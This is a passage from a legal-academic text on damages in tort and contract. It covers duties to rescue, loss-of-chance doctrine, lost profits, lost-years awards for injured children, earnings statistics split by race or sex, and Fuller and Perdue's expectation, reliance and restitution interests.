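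The change of baseline also determines the amount of damages. Suppose a lifeguard carelessly ignores a swimmer, who survives with injuries that cost him 500,000. With a prompt rescue, his injuries would have cost him 50,000. The lifeguard is liable for the difference of 450,000, but a holidaymaker who ignored the same swimmer owes nothing. The swimmer still has to prove that a prompt rescue would have reduced his injuries. Although the hospital had a duty to treat Barnett, his widow lost because she could not prove that treatment would have saved him.

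Perry points out that damages of this kind do not require any decline from the claimant's earlier position. He discusses Feinberg's example of a doctor who improves a patient's condition, but carelessly by less than she should have. Suppose the patient could earn 10,000 a year before the treatment and can earn 20,000 now, but would be earning 30,000 after competent treatment. He is 10,000 a year better off than before and still has a claim for 10,000 a year. Perry would not call this harm, because the doctor only failed to confer a benefit, but he accepts that "compensation" may be the right word for the damages. (Promises create many duties of this kind.)

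### Arguments for and against the rule

In *Stovin v Wise*, Lord Hoffmann defended the general rule partly because he thought a duty to rescue restricts liberty more than a duty to act carefully. A duty to throw a lifebelt makes people stop what they are doing, whereas a duty not to push others off piers leaves them free to do anything else. One reply is that throwing a lifebelt takes a few seconds, while drivers have to be careful every time they drive. A law could also be limited to easy rescues, but many small sacrifices can add up to a large one. If each modest donation to charity could save a life, a person might never be free to stop giving. A duty to rescue therefore needs some further limit, such as an emergency in front of the rescuer.

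Another argument is that the stranger on the pier did not cause the death, because the water did. Perry, following Moore, thinks that pure omissions cannot be causes, because a cause is an event and a failure to act is not. But the law readily treats omissions as causes once there is a duty. If the stranger's failure to throw the belt could not cause the death, neither could a lifeguard's. Perry can reply that the lifeguard is responsible for failing to prevent the death without having caused it. That may be correct, but the lifeguard's responsibility then depends on a duty, and an argument about causation cannot explain why the stranger has none.

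Lord Hoffmann called his moral argument against a duty to help "why pick on me?" If fifty people on a beach watch a man drown and any of them could have saved him, it seems arbitrary to make one of them pay. However, when there are several wrongdoers, courts already hold each of them liable and let them share the cost. The argument also does not apply when only one person could have helped.

These arguments make a reasonable but not overwhelming case for not holding private strangers liable when they fail to help. They are much weaker for public bodies. Norfolk County Council was responsible for that road, unlike one of fifty people on a beach, and Lord Nicholls, who dissented, thought it wrong to treat such a body like an indifferent onlooker. No one thinks police officers should be free to ignore black ice, either. The UK Supreme Court called their failure in *Tindall* "a serious dereliction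 of their public duty", and a disciplinary tribunal found all three officers guilty of misconduct. The better argument for protecting public bodies is the financial one in *Michael*, that taxpayers should not have to insure everyone against harm from other sources.

### Countries that punish a failure to rescue

Many countries in continental Europe make it a crime not to help. Section 323c of the German Criminal Code applies to people who fail to help in an accident or emergency when help is necessary and can reasonably be expected of them, in particular because it would not put them in serious danger or conflict with other important duties. The maximum penalty is a year in prison. Since 2017 the section has also applied to people who obstruct others' attempts to help, a rule that resembles the interference principle.

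French law is harsher. Under article 223-6 of the Penal Code, a person who deliberately fails to help someone in danger faces up to five years in prison and a fine of €75,000, or more if the victim is under 15. The duty applies only if the person could help without risk to themselves or others, and calling for help can be enough.

Vermont has had a similar duty since the 1960s. Anyone who knows that another person faces grave physical harm must give reasonable assistance, unless doing so would be dangerous or would interfere with important duties to others, or others are already helping. The maximum fine is $100. The statute also protects unpaid rescuers from civil claims unless they are grossly negligent.

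These laws show that a legislature can define an easy rescue well enough to require one, although terms such as "reasonable assistance" leave much for the courts to decide. A criminal penalty doesn't by itself entitle the victim to damages, but in France victims can claim compensation as part of the prosecution. Germany's Federal Court of Justice held in 2013 that section 323c protects the individual in danger, so that person can sue in tort over a failure to help. A German court therefore compares the victim's position with what it would have been if the bystander had helped, whereas an English or American court would normally find that the bystander owed no duty.

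## Uncertain profits, uncertain futures and lost chances

Even when someone had a duty to help, it may be impossible to know whether help would have worked. Suppose a swimmer drowns while the lifeguard is asleep, and a prompt rescue would have had a 40 per cent chance of saving him. A court could award his family nothing, 40 per cent of their loss or all of it. Which it awards depends more on what is uncertain than on the degree of uncertainty.

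As Fordham (2005) notes in *Loss of Chance*, courts apply the balance of probabilities to what might have happened without the defendant's fault as well as to past facts, so the swimmer's family recovers nothing. But once a claimant has proved an injury, courts value its future consequences by their probability. Lord Burrows confirmed this in *CCC v Sheffield Teaching Hospitals NHS Foundation Trust* (2026), a UK Supreme Court case, adding that courts ignore fanciful chances. So if a knee injury carries a 20 per cent risk of arthritis that would cost 50,000, that risk adds 10,000 to the award.

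English courts also use probabilities for what third parties would have done, though not for what the claimant would have done.

| What is uncertain | Usual English approach | Award for a 40 per cent chance of 100,000 |
|---|---|---|
| What happened in the past | Balance of probabilities | Nothing |
| What the claimant would have done | Balance of probabilities | Nothing |
| Whether prompt treatment would have cured a patient | Balance of probabilities | Nothing |
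| What a third party would have done | Value of the chance | 40,000 |
| What a proven injury will lead to | Value of the chance | 40,000 |

### Lost profits

American contract law has a separate rule for losses that are hard to measure. Under section 352 of the Restatement (Second) of Contracts, claimants cannot recover more than the evidence establishes with reasonable certainty. The rule limits the amount they recover but does not necessarily defeat the claim. A shopkeeper who hoped to make 100,000 but can prove only 30,000 recovers 30,000.

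Courts once went further and refused to award lost profits to any new business, because it had no past results from which to estimate them. Most American courts have abandoned this new-business rule and now ask how good the evidence is. In *Fera v Village Plaza* (1976), a landlord promised space for a book and wine shop, then let it to someone else. The Michigan Supreme Court reinstated a jury's award of $200,000 for lost profits, although the shop had never opened. The commentary on section 352 suggests that a new business can use market surveys, expert evidence and the records of similar businesses.

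A new business can still fail to meet the standard, as *Kenford v County of Erie* (1986) shows. The county had agreed to build a domed stadium near Buffalo and have a private company manage it for twenty years, but the county never built the stadium. New York's highest court accepted that the company's experts had used respectable methods and produced a great deal of evidence, but it refused to award the lost profits because a twenty-year forecast for such an unusual building depended on too many assumptions. The judges also doubted that the parties had expected the county to be liable for those profits.

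The usual reply to this kind of reasoning comes from *Bigelow v RKO Radio Pictures* (1946). The owners of a Chicago cinema proved that film distributors and rival cinemas had conspired to withhold new films from it until other cinemas had shown them. Nobody could know what the cinema would have earned in a free market. The owners compared its profits with a similar cinema's and with its own earlier profits, and the jury awarded them $120,000. The US Supreme Court upheld the verdict, reasoning that wrongdoers should bear the risk of uncertainty they created.

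Courts often reconcile these ideas by requiring the claimant to prove that the wrong caused some loss, but accepting a reasonable estimate of the amount. The American Law Institute's drafts on tort remedies make the same distinction. English judges are similarly flexible about amounts. In *CCC*, Lord Reed quoted a Victorian judge who thought that demanding more certainty than the circumstances allow would be "the vainest pedantry".

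The distinction between whether there was a loss and how large it was is less helpful for profits. If the stadium might have lost money, both are uncertain. Suppose a venture had an even chance of earning 200,000 and an even chance of breaking even. Its expected profit was 100,000, and a buyer might have paid something close to that for it. Yet the company cannot show that it would more likely than not have made any profit, so a strict court would award nothing for lost profits, though the company may be able to recover what it spent in reliance on the contract. Blaming the wrongdoer for the uncertainty is a good reason to accept a rough estimate, but it doesn't produce a figure or justify assuming that the venture would have succeeded.

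### Chances that depended on other people

*Chaplin v Hicks* (1911) offers another way to value an uncertain gain. Hicks, an actor and theatre manager, ran a beauty contest in which newspaper readers chose fifty finalists, twelve of whom would win three-year stage engagements. Chaplin was a finalist, but Hicks's letter reached her too late for the final selection. He argued that nobody could say whether she would have won. The Court of Appeal upheld a jury's award of £100 for the chance she had lost.

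If she had been required to prove on the balance of probabilities that she would have won a place, she would have recovered nothing, since twelve places among fifty women gave her on average a 24 per cent chance. The engagements paid between £3 and £5 a week, or about £624 on average over the three years, and 24 per cent of that is roughly £150. She would also have had to work for the money, so the jury's figure seems sensible.

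The modern English rule comes from *Allied Maples v Simmons & Simmons* (1995). A company was buying a group of shops, and its solicitors failed to warn it that the contract exposed it to liabilities on old leases. With proper advice it could have asked the seller for protection, but the seller might have refused. CMS's *Supreme Court guidance on loss of a chance claims* calls this a lost transaction opportunity. The company had to prove on the balance of probabilities that it would have asked. It then had to show only a real or substantial chance that the seller would have agreed, which the court would value.

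The combination can produce odd figures. Suppose the protection was worth 100,000, the client was 60 per cent likely to ask for it, and the seller was 40 per cent likely to agree if asked. The client recovers 40,000, because the court treats the client's request as certain. Multiplying the two probabilities would give 24,000. If the client was 45 per cent likely to ask, it recovers nothing, although multiplying would give 18,000.

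In *Perry v Raleys Solicitors* (2019), the UK Supreme Court defended this division as clear and based on common sense, in a passage quoted by the UKSC Blog. Perry was a retired miner with a hand condition caused by vibrating tools. A government compensation scheme offered extra money to miners who could no longer do certain household tasks without help. Perry settled his claim without this money and later sued his solicitors for failing to advise him properly. The trial judge found that he could do all six tasks unaided, according to *Perry v Raleys*, a note by the law firm DWF, so he could not honestly have claimed the extra money.

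The Court of Appeal nevertheless awarded Perry £14,556.15 for the lost chance, but the UK Supreme Court restored the trial judge's decision. Perry knew what he could do with his own hands, so it was fair to make him prove it. This is a good practical reason for treating claimants differently from third parties, who may not want to give evidence. That reason is weaker where the other party to a lost deal is available and willing to testify.

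### Lost chances of a cure

English judges have refused to apply this reasoning to medical treatment. In *Hotson v East Berkshire Area Health Authority* (1987), a boy of thirteen injured his hip in a fall, and a hospital took five days to diagnose the injury correctly. The joint lost its blood supply and was permanently damaged. The trial judge found a 75 per cent chance that this would have happened even with prompt treatment. He valued the disability at £46,000 and awarded a quarter of that sum, £11,500.

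The House of Lords overturned that award because, as *English law for the surgeon III* explains, the hip would probably have deteriorated in any case. The judges saw this as a question of past fact, namely whether enough blood vessels were intact to save the joint when the boy arrived at the hospital. Since they probably were not, the law treated the fall as the sole cause.

The patient in *Gregg v. Scott* (2005) had a stronger argument, because his condition was still developing when the doctor made the mistake. The doctor mistook a cancerous lump under the patient's arm for a harmless one. This delayed treatment by nine months and reduced the patient's chance of disease-free survival from 42 to 25 per cent. The House of Lords rejected his claim by three to two, because he would probably not have been cured even with prompt treatment.

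Lord Nicholls, dissenting, thought it irrational to compensate a patient who loses a 55 per cent prospect of recovery but not one who loses a 45 per cent prospect, since both have lost something important. Baroness Hale, in the majority, was concerned that lawyers could redescribe almost any injury claim as the loss of a chance, and that claimants who now recover in full would have their awards cut. Another complication was that Gregg was still alive ten years after the misdiagnosis. Had he lived on as one of the fortunate 25 per cent, it would have been hard to say how much life expectancy he had lost.

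The High Court of Australia unanimously took the majority's view in *Tabet v Gett* (2010). A doctor failed to order a brain scan for a six-year-old girl, and other doctors found her tumour a day later, after a seizure. The trial judge thought the delay had cost her a 40 per cent chance of a better outcome and awarded damages for it. The High Court held that she could not recover for the lost chance and had to prove that the delay had probably made her brain damage worse. Australian courts do award damages for lost commercial opportunities, such as a 40 per cent chance of winning a contract.

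### The proportional award in *Matsuyama*

About half the American states have taken the opposite approach. In *Matsuyama v. Birnbaum* (2008), decided by the Massachusetts Supreme Judicial Court, a patient had complained of stomach trouble since before he first saw Dr Birnbaum in 1995. Birnbaum knew that the patient had several risk factors for stomach cancer, but did not order the tests that would have found it until May 1999. The patient died that October. The jury found that he had a 37.5 per cent chance of survival when the negligence began.

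The judges kept the balance of probabilities as the standard of proof but treated the lost chance itself as the injury. The family therefore had to show that the doctor had probably reduced the chance of survival, not that he had probably caused the death. Teng describes this as changing the currency of the loss from life to a chance of life. The court limited its decision to medical negligence, where good statistics are often available and patients pay doctors to improve their chances.

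The award is D × (s − t), where D is full damages for the death, s is the chance of survival with proper care, and t is the chance that remained after the negligence. In the court's example, full damages are $600,000 and the chance of survival falls from 45 to 15 per cent, so the family receives 30 per cent of full damages, or $180,000.

The trial judge did not have the jury subtract the patient's remaining chance, which experts had put at up to 5 per cent. The jury valued the death at $875,000 and, on the judge's instructions, multiplied this by 0.375 to get $328,125. Subtracting 0.05 from the multiplier would have reduced the award to $284,375, but the defendants had not properly objected to the mistake, so the larger award stood.

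A less obvious problem with the formula is that it can make the doctor pay less in total than the damages for the deaths the negligence caused. Of 100 patients like the one in the court's example, 45 would survive with proper care, but only 15 survive after the negligence. The negligence therefore caused 30 of the 85 deaths, and at $600,000 each, the damages for those 30 total $18 million. But if the 85 bereaved families each receive $180,000, the doctor pays only $15.3 million. To make the totals match, each family would have to receive 30/85 of $600,000, about $211,765. In general, the award would be D × (s − t)/(1 − t), where D is the full damages for a death, s is the chance of survival with proper care, and t is the chance after the negligence. This assumes that the negligence never saves anyone.

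The court's formula does give $18 million if the 15 survivors can also claim $180,000 each. If the lost chance is itself the injury, they can claim, because they lost it too. But most people would find it strange to compensate a cured patient for losing a chance of being cured, so the theory does not fit the arithmetic very well.

A claim can also fail under the traditional rule when the patient started with a better than even chance of survival. In *Renzi v. Paredes* (2008), decided alongside *Matsuyama*, doctors' negligence raised the risk of death from 42 to 70 per cent. Of every 100 such patients, 70 would die, but 42 would have died anyway, so the negligence caused only 28 of the 70 deaths, or 40 per cent. Pressman explains in *Probabilistic Tort Law* (2026) that a claimant can prove causation by such figures only if the negligence more than doubles the risk. The court allowed damages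 for the lost chance, but warned that a jury may award damages for either the death or the lost chance, not both (quoted in the Massachusetts jury instruction *Loss of Chance*).

Pressman counts 24 states that use some version of the loss-of-chance doctrine, based on a 2015 survey that found 17 states had rejected it, four had put off deciding and five had not considered it. Since then, North Carolina's highest court has left the matter to the legislature, and Maryland's has reaffirmed its rejection. Hawaii's highest court decided that it didn't need the doctrine because its existing test of causation could deal with lost chances. Recent Restatement drafts on medical malpractice and tort remedies favour treating the lost chance as the injury.

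### Payments over a hundred patients

The rules create different incentives for doctors. Suppose two clinics each treat 100 patients carelessly and all of them die. Proper care would have saved 40 of the first clinic's patients and 60 of the second's. The loss from each death is 600,000.

| | First clinic (40 per cent) | Second clinic (60 per cent) | Both clinics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value of the deaths it caused | 24 million | 36 million | 60 million |
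| All or nothing | Nothing | 60 million | 60 million |
| Proportional only where the claimant would otherwise lose | 24 million | 60 million | 84 million |
| Proportional in every case | 24 million | 36 million | 60 million |

Under the all-or-nothing rule, the two clinics together happen to pay the right total, but neither pays the right amount. The first has no financial reason to take care, and the second pays for 40 deaths it did not cause. The Massachusetts Supreme Judicial Court made the point about defendants like the first clinic, quoting an earlier case that called the rule a "blanket release from liability". Most American courts that accept lost chances correct this underpayment, but they still award full damages when the claimant can prove causation in the ordinary way, so defendants like the second clinic continue to overpay.

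Pressman would make awards proportional in every tort case. He compares two lawsuits over medical products. In one, a swine flu vaccine multiplied the risk of a nerve disease by about 3.4, which implies a probability of about 71 per cent that it caused the claimant's illness, and the claimant recovered in full. In the other, a contraceptive device raised the risk of a pelvic infection from 3 per cent to between 3.9 and 5.7 per cent, which implies a probability of between 23 and 47 per cent, and the claimant recovered nothing. It is hard to see why that difference should decide between full recovery and none.

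Proportional awards look worse when considered family by family. Of the first clinic's 100 families, 60 would receive 240,000 for a death that proper care would not have prevented, and 40 would receive only 240,000 of the 600,000 they had lost. Every award would be wrong, whereas paying nothing is wrong only for the 40. The errors also add up to less when nothing is paid, at 24 million rather than 28.8 million. The case for proportional awards therefore rests mainly on deterrence and on spreading the errors evenly. Those are strong reasons, particularly since the 40 families who suffer under the traditional rule cannot show who they are.

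### Whether a person can lose a chance

Lord Hoffmann made a more basic objection in *Gregg*. As a CMS note explains, he held that everything has a determinate cause, even if nobody knows what it is. On this view, Gregg's cancer either would or would not have responded to earlier treatment. The apparent chance reflected only a gap in knowledge, and the law deals with such gaps through the burden of proof.

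One reply is that people value chances and will pay for them, but this doesn't show that losing a chance leaves someone worse off in the end. A patient would pay a good deal to raise the prospect of a cure from 25 to 42 per cent. People will also buy a lottery ticket after the draw if nobody has yet looked at the numbers. If someone burns a losing ticket, its owner loses only the opportunity to sell it.

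If the objection applies to everything, however, it would also defeat the claim against Hicks, whose choice among the finalists presumably had causes too. Lord Hoffmann treated human decisions as an exception, which fits the cases but is hard to justify in principle. A jury may be more confident in guessing how a theatre manager would have chosen than a doctor can be in predicting how a tumour would have behaved.

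Pressman avoids the problem by treating the death, not the chance, as the loss. The percentage then measures how likely it is that the defendant caused the death. This seems the better account because it does not require chances to exist apart from what people know, and it explains why a cured patient should get nothing. But it openly abandons the balance of probabilities, which the Massachusetts approach at least appears to preserve.

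English law has relaxed the standard in one group of cases. In *Fairchild v Glenhaven Funeral Services* (2002), workers developed mesothelioma, a cancer of the lining of the lungs or abdomen, after several employers had wrongly exposed them to asbestos. Medical science could not identify whose asbestos was responsible. The House of Lords held each employer liable for having materially increased the risk, because otherwise none of them would have had to pay. In 2006 it limited each employer's liability to its share of the risk, but Parliament quickly restored full liability for mesothelioma. A victim can therefore receive full damages by proving increased risk instead of causation, whereas Gregg received nothing for an increase in risk of 17 percentage points.

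### A child's lost working life

The claimant in *CCC* had no earnings record. A hospital's negligence at her birth in 2015 left her with a severe brain injury and a life expectancy of 29. The parties agreed that she would otherwise have gained qualifications, worked until 68 and then received a pension. They also agreed on £160,000 for the earnings she would lose up to age 29. They disagreed about the "lost years", the decades after 29 when she would have been alive and working but for the negligence.

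English adults could already recover earnings for such years, minus living expenses, which a claimant who dies early will not have. But in *Croke v Wiseman* (1981) the Court of Appeal had refused such awards to young children, mainly because they had no dependants who would need the money. In February 2026 the UK Supreme Court overruled that decision by four to one.

Lord Reed said that the loss is the claimant's own, so it does not matter whether anyone depends on her. Difficulty of proof is also no reason to award nothing, especially when the defendant caused the difficulty by injuring her before she could show any talents. The parties had estimated her earnings up to age 29, and the same evidence could be used for later years. Lord Stephens imagined identical twins injured in the same accident, one expected to live to 30 and the other to 40. Without lost-years damages, the twin with the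 shorter life would receive less, although both had lost the same career.

The contrast with *Gregg* depends on what the claimant has to prove first. The hospital had certainly injured this child, so the court could value the career she might have had according to how likely it was. The court did not go on to value Gregg's chances because he could not prove that the delay had deprived him of a cure.

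Lady Rose, dissenting, thought that the evidence described the child's mother, aunts and brother, and the average earnings of other women, rather than the child herself. A court can look at an adult's abilities and work history, but it can only guess whether a baby would have taken after her relatives. Lady Rose also saw a risk of unfairness to defendants. Lawyers would rely on a successful family when there was one, but a court would hardly assume that the child of a man who had spent most of his life in prison would follow his example.

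She accepted that this objection also applies to earnings before 29. She would still have allowed those, because an injured child needs money while alive but not after death. Need explains why society might treat the two periods differently, but it fits poorly with a rule that measures loss. The trial judge had in any case awarded a lump sum of £6,866,615 and £394,940 a year. If the evidence was good enough to value the child's earnings in her twenties, the majority seem right that it still had some value for estimating her later earnings.

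The amount has not yet been decided. Her lawyers claimed £823,506, based on net earnings of £34,262 a year until retirement and a pension of £17,500 a year, with half deducted for living expenses. The trial judge had said the true figure would be substantially lower.

The case also left open whether courts should make lost-years awards at all, because nobody challenged them. Lord Burrows doubted that people can suffer financial loss after death. One answer, which Australian and Canadian courts accept, is that the injury immediately reduces the claimant's earning capacity, much as damage reduces the value of a machine. On that view, she suffers the whole loss while alive. Lord Burrows was uneasy about describing a human being in this way and hoped that a larger panel of judges would reconsider the issue.

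### Earnings tables split by race or sex

When a child has no work history, lawyers turn to statistics. In 1985 an English judge said that an actuary's predictions were barely more accurate than an astrologer's, but English courts now routinely use the Ogden Tables, which turn an annual loss into a lump sum after allowing for early death and for the return on investing the money. Lady Rose pointed out, however, that the tables don't show what someone would have earned each year. For that, lawyers rely on average earnings, which they can break down by education, occupation, race or sex.

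Suppose women with a certain level of education earn 30,000 a year on average and men 40,000. Over a forty-year career, ignoring interest, a girl's award would be 1.2 million and a boy's 1.6 million for the same injury. A combined average would give each of them 1.4 million.

The agreed sum in *CCC* was based on women's average earnings. Canadian courts have generally used the same basis, sometimes with an increase because they expect the gap between men's and women's earnings to narrow. In *Toneguzzo-Norvell v Burnaby Hospital* (1994), which Lord Reed discussed, the Supreme Court of Canada dealt with an award of this kind for a girl injured at birth.

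Some American judges and legislators have rejected such statistics. In *G.M.M. v Kimpson* (2015), lead dust in a Brooklyn flat had injured a young boy whose parents both had degrees. The defendant wanted to show that the boy was unlikely to have earned an advanced degree because he was Hispanic. The federal judge, Jack Weinstein, held that the Constitution did not allow the court to reduce the boy's damages on that basis. Since 2020 a California statute has forbidden courts to reduce damages for lost earnings because of race, ethnicity or gender. The new Restatement on tort remedies has a similar rule.

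The argument for using the statistics is that damages should reflect what would have happened, and women and minorities earn less on average. The statistics hardly matter for an adult with a career, because her own salary is better evidence. The argument is weaker than it looks for a baby such as the claimant in *CCC*, who would have worked until about 2083, because nobody knows what the earnings gap will be by then. Part of the gap also results from discrimination, which would be unlawful if an employer practised it openly. Lower awards also make it cheaper to injure girls or to leave lead paint in the homes of minority families.

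These seem good reasons to exclude the tables, even if the estimates are less accurate without them. But excluding them does not remove the differences completely, because courts can still consider the parents' education and jobs, which themselves reflect past discrimination. Lord Reed distinguished such evidence from "mere prejudice or stereotyping" because it concerns the particular child's family. Lady Rose replied by asking whether, if a man owned a prosperous business, a court would assume that his daughter, as well as his son, would have followed him into it.

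## Expectation, reliance and restitution in contract damages

A company that cannot prove its lost profits with reasonable certainty will often claim the money it spent instead. This appears to change the baseline from a world in which the other side kept the contract to one in which the company never signed it.

Fuller and Perdue's *The Reliance Interest in Contract Damages* (1936) gave these baselines the names that lawyers still use. Damages for the expectation interest put the claimant in the position he would be in if the defendant had performed the contract. Damages for the reliance interest undo the harm he suffered by acting on the promise. Courts protect the restitution interest by making the defendant give back any benefit the claimant conferred on him.

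Fuller and Perdue described the reliance baseline historically, as the claimant's position before the promise. But they also counted the other deals he had passed up as losses, which makes sense only if the baseline is counterfactual. The Restatement (Second) of Contracts, which adopted their scheme, defines the baseline as the position he would be in if the parties had never made the contract.

### A building and a hand

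The Restatement works out all three figures for one building contract, in a passage that Open Casebook's *Remedies* reprints. A builder agrees to put up a building for $100,000, and the work would cost him $90,000. The owner then repudiates the contract (refuses to go through with it).

| Interest | Owner repudiates before any work | Owner repudiates after the builder has spent $60,000 |
|---|---|---|
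| Expectation | $10,000 | $70,000 |
| Reliance | nothing | $60,000 |
| Restitution | nothing | $40,000 |

In the last column, the builder has received no money and can salvage nothing. If the owner had kept to the contract, the builder would have received $100,000 but spent another $30,000, so he has lost $70,000, which is the $60,000 he has spent plus his $10,000 profit. The reliance figure leaves out the profit because he would not have made it without the contract. The restitution figure is what the unfinished building is worth to the owner.

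That last figure depends heavily on what counts as a benefit. Fuller and Perdue imagine an employer who hires someone to cast spells. The spell-caster works hard, but the employer has benefited only if getting what you agreed to pay for counts as a benefit even when it doesn't make you richer.

In *Hawkins v. McGee* (1929), a surgeon promised a boy a perfect hand. He replaced scar tissue from a burn on the boy's palm with skin from the boy's chest, but the operation made the hand worse. The trial judge told the jury to consider the pain of the operation and its ill effects on the hand. The New Hampshire Supreme Court held that this was wrong, and compared the surgeon to someone who builds a machine and warrants that it will do certain work. FindLaw's *Hawkins v. McGee Case Summary* explains that the boy's loss was therefore the difference in value between the perfect hand and the one he ended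 up with.

Suppose a perfect hand is worth 10,000, and the boy's scarred hand was worth 6,000 before the operation and 4,000 after it. He paid a fee of 100, and a jury would value his pain at 500. His expectation loss is 6,000. His reliance loss is 2,600, made up of the 2,000 fall in the hand's value, the pain and the fee. Restitution would return only the fee.

The trial judge's instruction was close to a reliance measure. On the expectation baseline, neither the pain nor the ill effects of the operation should be added to the 6,000, because a successful operation would have hurt too and the 6,000 already includes the ill effects.

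### Paying for something the claimant never had

The expectation measure gives the boy the value of a perfect hand, although he did not have one when he met the surgeon. Fuller and Perdue thought this "a queer kind of 'compensation'" and that courts had the least reason to protect the expectation interest. If A takes one unit of wealth from B, the gap between them grows by two units, and this is the argument for restitution. If B loses one unit by relying on A's promise and A gains nothing, the gap grows by one. A promisee who has neither paid nor relied is only disappointed, yet contract law ordinarily gives him the full value of the promise.

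"The Reliance Interest in Contract Damages" finds some familiar explanations for expectation damages inadequate. People resent broken promises, but courts do not choose which promises to enforce by how much resentment a breach would cause. The theory that a contract is a kind of private law does not help much either, because most contracts don't specify what should happen after a breach. A promise of future payment has a market value today, so breaking it resembles damage to property. But it has that value partly because courts enforce it, which makes this explanation partly circular.

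They answered that expectation damages are often the best way to protect reliance. A doctor's full fee for a missed appointment is the promised price, but it also makes up for the patient she could have seen instead. Suppose, similarly, that a buyer orders wheat for 100, the price every other merchant was offering. By the delivery date the price is 130, and the seller defaults. The buyer has lost a gain of 30 on this contract, but he would have made the same 30 by buying from someone else. In a perfect market, the expectation and reliance baselines therefore produce the same sum. If the next-best offer was 110, however, his reliance loss is only 20, and lost opportunities cannot justify the other 10 in expectation damages.

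To justify the rest, Fuller and Perdue turned to proof and incentives. Lost opportunities are hard to prove, whereas the value of the promised performance is usually easier to establish. A measure that courts can apply easily also deters breach more effectively. And people will act on agreements more readily if they don't have to keep evidence of everything they did or gave up because of them. Fuller and Perdue compared enforcing a promise that nobody had relied on with fining a driver who goes through a red light on an empty road. (Economists have since developed a separate argument from incentives.)

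These reasons suit commercial bargains better than gifts. In 1926, members of the American Law Institute discussed an uncle who promises his nephew Johnny $1,000, and Johnny relies on the promise to buy a car for $500. Samuel Williston, who was drafting the first Restatement of Contracts, would have made the uncle pay $1,000, because he thought a promise was either binding or not. A member named Coudert thought justice required only $500. Coudert's answer seems better if Johnny's reliance is the only reason for enforcing the promise, especially since Johnny can easily prove what he paid for the car.

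In *The Expectation and Reliance Interests in Contract Theory*, a reply to Fuller and Perdue, Peter Benson defends expectation damages in the law's own terms as ordinary compensation. He argues that the agreement itself gives the promisee a right to the performance, even before anyone has delivered anything. On this view, a breach takes away something that already belongs to the promisee, and damages pay its value.

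Fuller and Perdue could answer that the promisee has this right only because the law grants it. But owning a bicycle also depends on legal rules, and nobody finds it odd to compensate the owner when someone wrecks it. Fuller and Perdue themselves pointed out that damages for trespass pay for future uses of the land. Benson's reply therefore removes much of the apparent paradox. It explains less well why the law should create such a right as soon as two people exchange promises, before either has acted on them.

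Craswell (2000), in *Against Fuller and Perdue*, objects to the classification itself, arguing that modern theories of contract hardly use it and that it obscures both similarities between remedies with different names and differences between remedies with the same name. In one of Fuller and Perdue's own examples, a farmer buys a cow that the seller warrants to be healthy, and it infects the rest of the herd. The herd would have stayed healthy if the cow had been sound or if the farmer had never bought it, so the expectation and reliance baselines give the same damages for the herd. The labels are still convenient for stating which imagined world a court has in mind, but Craswell seems right that they often don't determine the amount of damages.

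### Contracts that would have lost money

Reliance damages become controversial when the claimant made a bad bargain. Suppose an owner repudiates a building contract. Let P be the price, C the total cost of the work and S what the builder has already spent. The builder no longer has to spend C − S, so his expectation loss is P − (C − S). This equals S + (P − C), his spending plus his expected profit. If the contract would have lost money, P − C is negative and his expectation loss is less than he spent.

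Suppose the building would have cost $120,000 instead of $90,000, and the builder has spent $60,000. His expectation loss is $40,000. If he could recover the full $60,000, he would avoid the $20,000 loss he would have made had the owner performed the contract.

Courts do not normally allow this. Fuller and Perdue's principle was that a court should not "knowingly" put claimants in a better position than full performance would have. The breach did not cause the other $20,000 of the builder's loss, since he would have lost that much even if he had finished the job. Deceit is different because the wrong is the lie that led to the bargain, as with the $200 horse. Fuller and Perdue would have allowed for exceptions after a particularly inexcusable breach, but the extra money would then be a penalty.

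Reliance damages are limited to what performance would have been worth to the claimant, which can be far more than the contract price. In *Nurse v Barns* (1664), a man agreed to pay £10 to use premises for six months and bought stock for a business there. The owner broke the agreement, and the man recovered the £500 he had lost on the stock. Fuller and Perdue saw no reason to limit him to £10, though they would have deducted any loss the business would have made if the owner had kept the agreement.

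Restitution can exceed the expectation loss. In *Bush v Canfield* (Connecticut, 1818), a buyer had paid $5,000 towards 2,000 barrels of flour at $7 a barrel. The price fell to $5.50, and the seller delivered nothing. Performance would have left the buyer $3,000 worse off, so his expectation loss was only $2,000, but he recovered the whole $5,000. It seems fair that a seller should not keep money for flour he never delivered, but this reason concerns the seller's gain, not the buyer's loss.

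### Who has to prove that the contract would have lost money

The expectation formula is enough when the profit or loss on a contract is known, so claims for wasted spending matter mainly when it is not. The American judge Learned Hand gave the leading answer to that uncertainty in *L Albert & Son v Armstrong Rubber Co* (1949), which the High Court of Australia discussed in *Cessnock City Council v 123 259 932 Pty Ltd* (2024). A rubber company had ordered four machines and spent $3,000 on a foundation for them. Two arrived so late that the company was entitled to reject all four, but it did not prove what the machines would have earned. Hand let the company recover the $3,000, less whatever the seller could prove the company would have lost on the contract. Like the US Supreme Court in *Bigelow*, he thought the wrongdoer should bear the risk of that uncertainty.

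Two years later the High Court of Australia took a similar approach in *McRae v Commonwealth Disposals Commission* (1951). The Commission, a government body, had sold the wreck of an oil tanker on "Jourmaund Reef" for £285. The buyers spent about £3,000 looking for it, but there was no tanker there. Restitution would have returned only the £285. The court could not calculate an expectation loss because it had no way to value a nonexistent tanker.

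The Commission argued that the buyers had not proved any loss, because they might not have made a profit even if the wreck had been real. The judges called this argument "far from being negligible" but rejected it. Without a tanker, the expedition was certain to waste the buyers' money. This was enough to shift the burden of proof to the Commission, which could not show that the buyers would have wasted the money even if the tanker had been there.

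The sums were much larger in *Commonwealth v Amann Aviation* (1991). Amann had a three-year government contract to patrol Australia's northern coast by air, and spent heavily on buying and equipping aircraft that were worth much less on resale. Hearsay's *Unpacking Cessnock* notes that Amann did not have all the aircraft ready on time. The government wrongfully ended the contract after six months.

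The trial judge found that Amann would have made $820,000 over the three years. He halved this because he thought there was an even chance that the government would have ended the contract lawfully. On appeal, the Full Court of the Federal Court instead awarded Amann $5,475,184, before interest, for its wasted spending, and the High Court upheld that award by four to three.

The outcome depended largely on what would have happened after the three years. Amann had a strong prospect of renewal, because by then it would have written down the cost of its aircraft and competitors would have struggled to match its price. Without renewal, it would not have recovered what it had spent on preparations. The breach made it impossible to find out whether Amann would have recovered this money, and the government could not prove that it would not have. The majority also refused to reduce the award for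 the chance of lawful termination, which the Full Court had put at 20 per cent. Two of the dissenting judges would have made some deduction for it.

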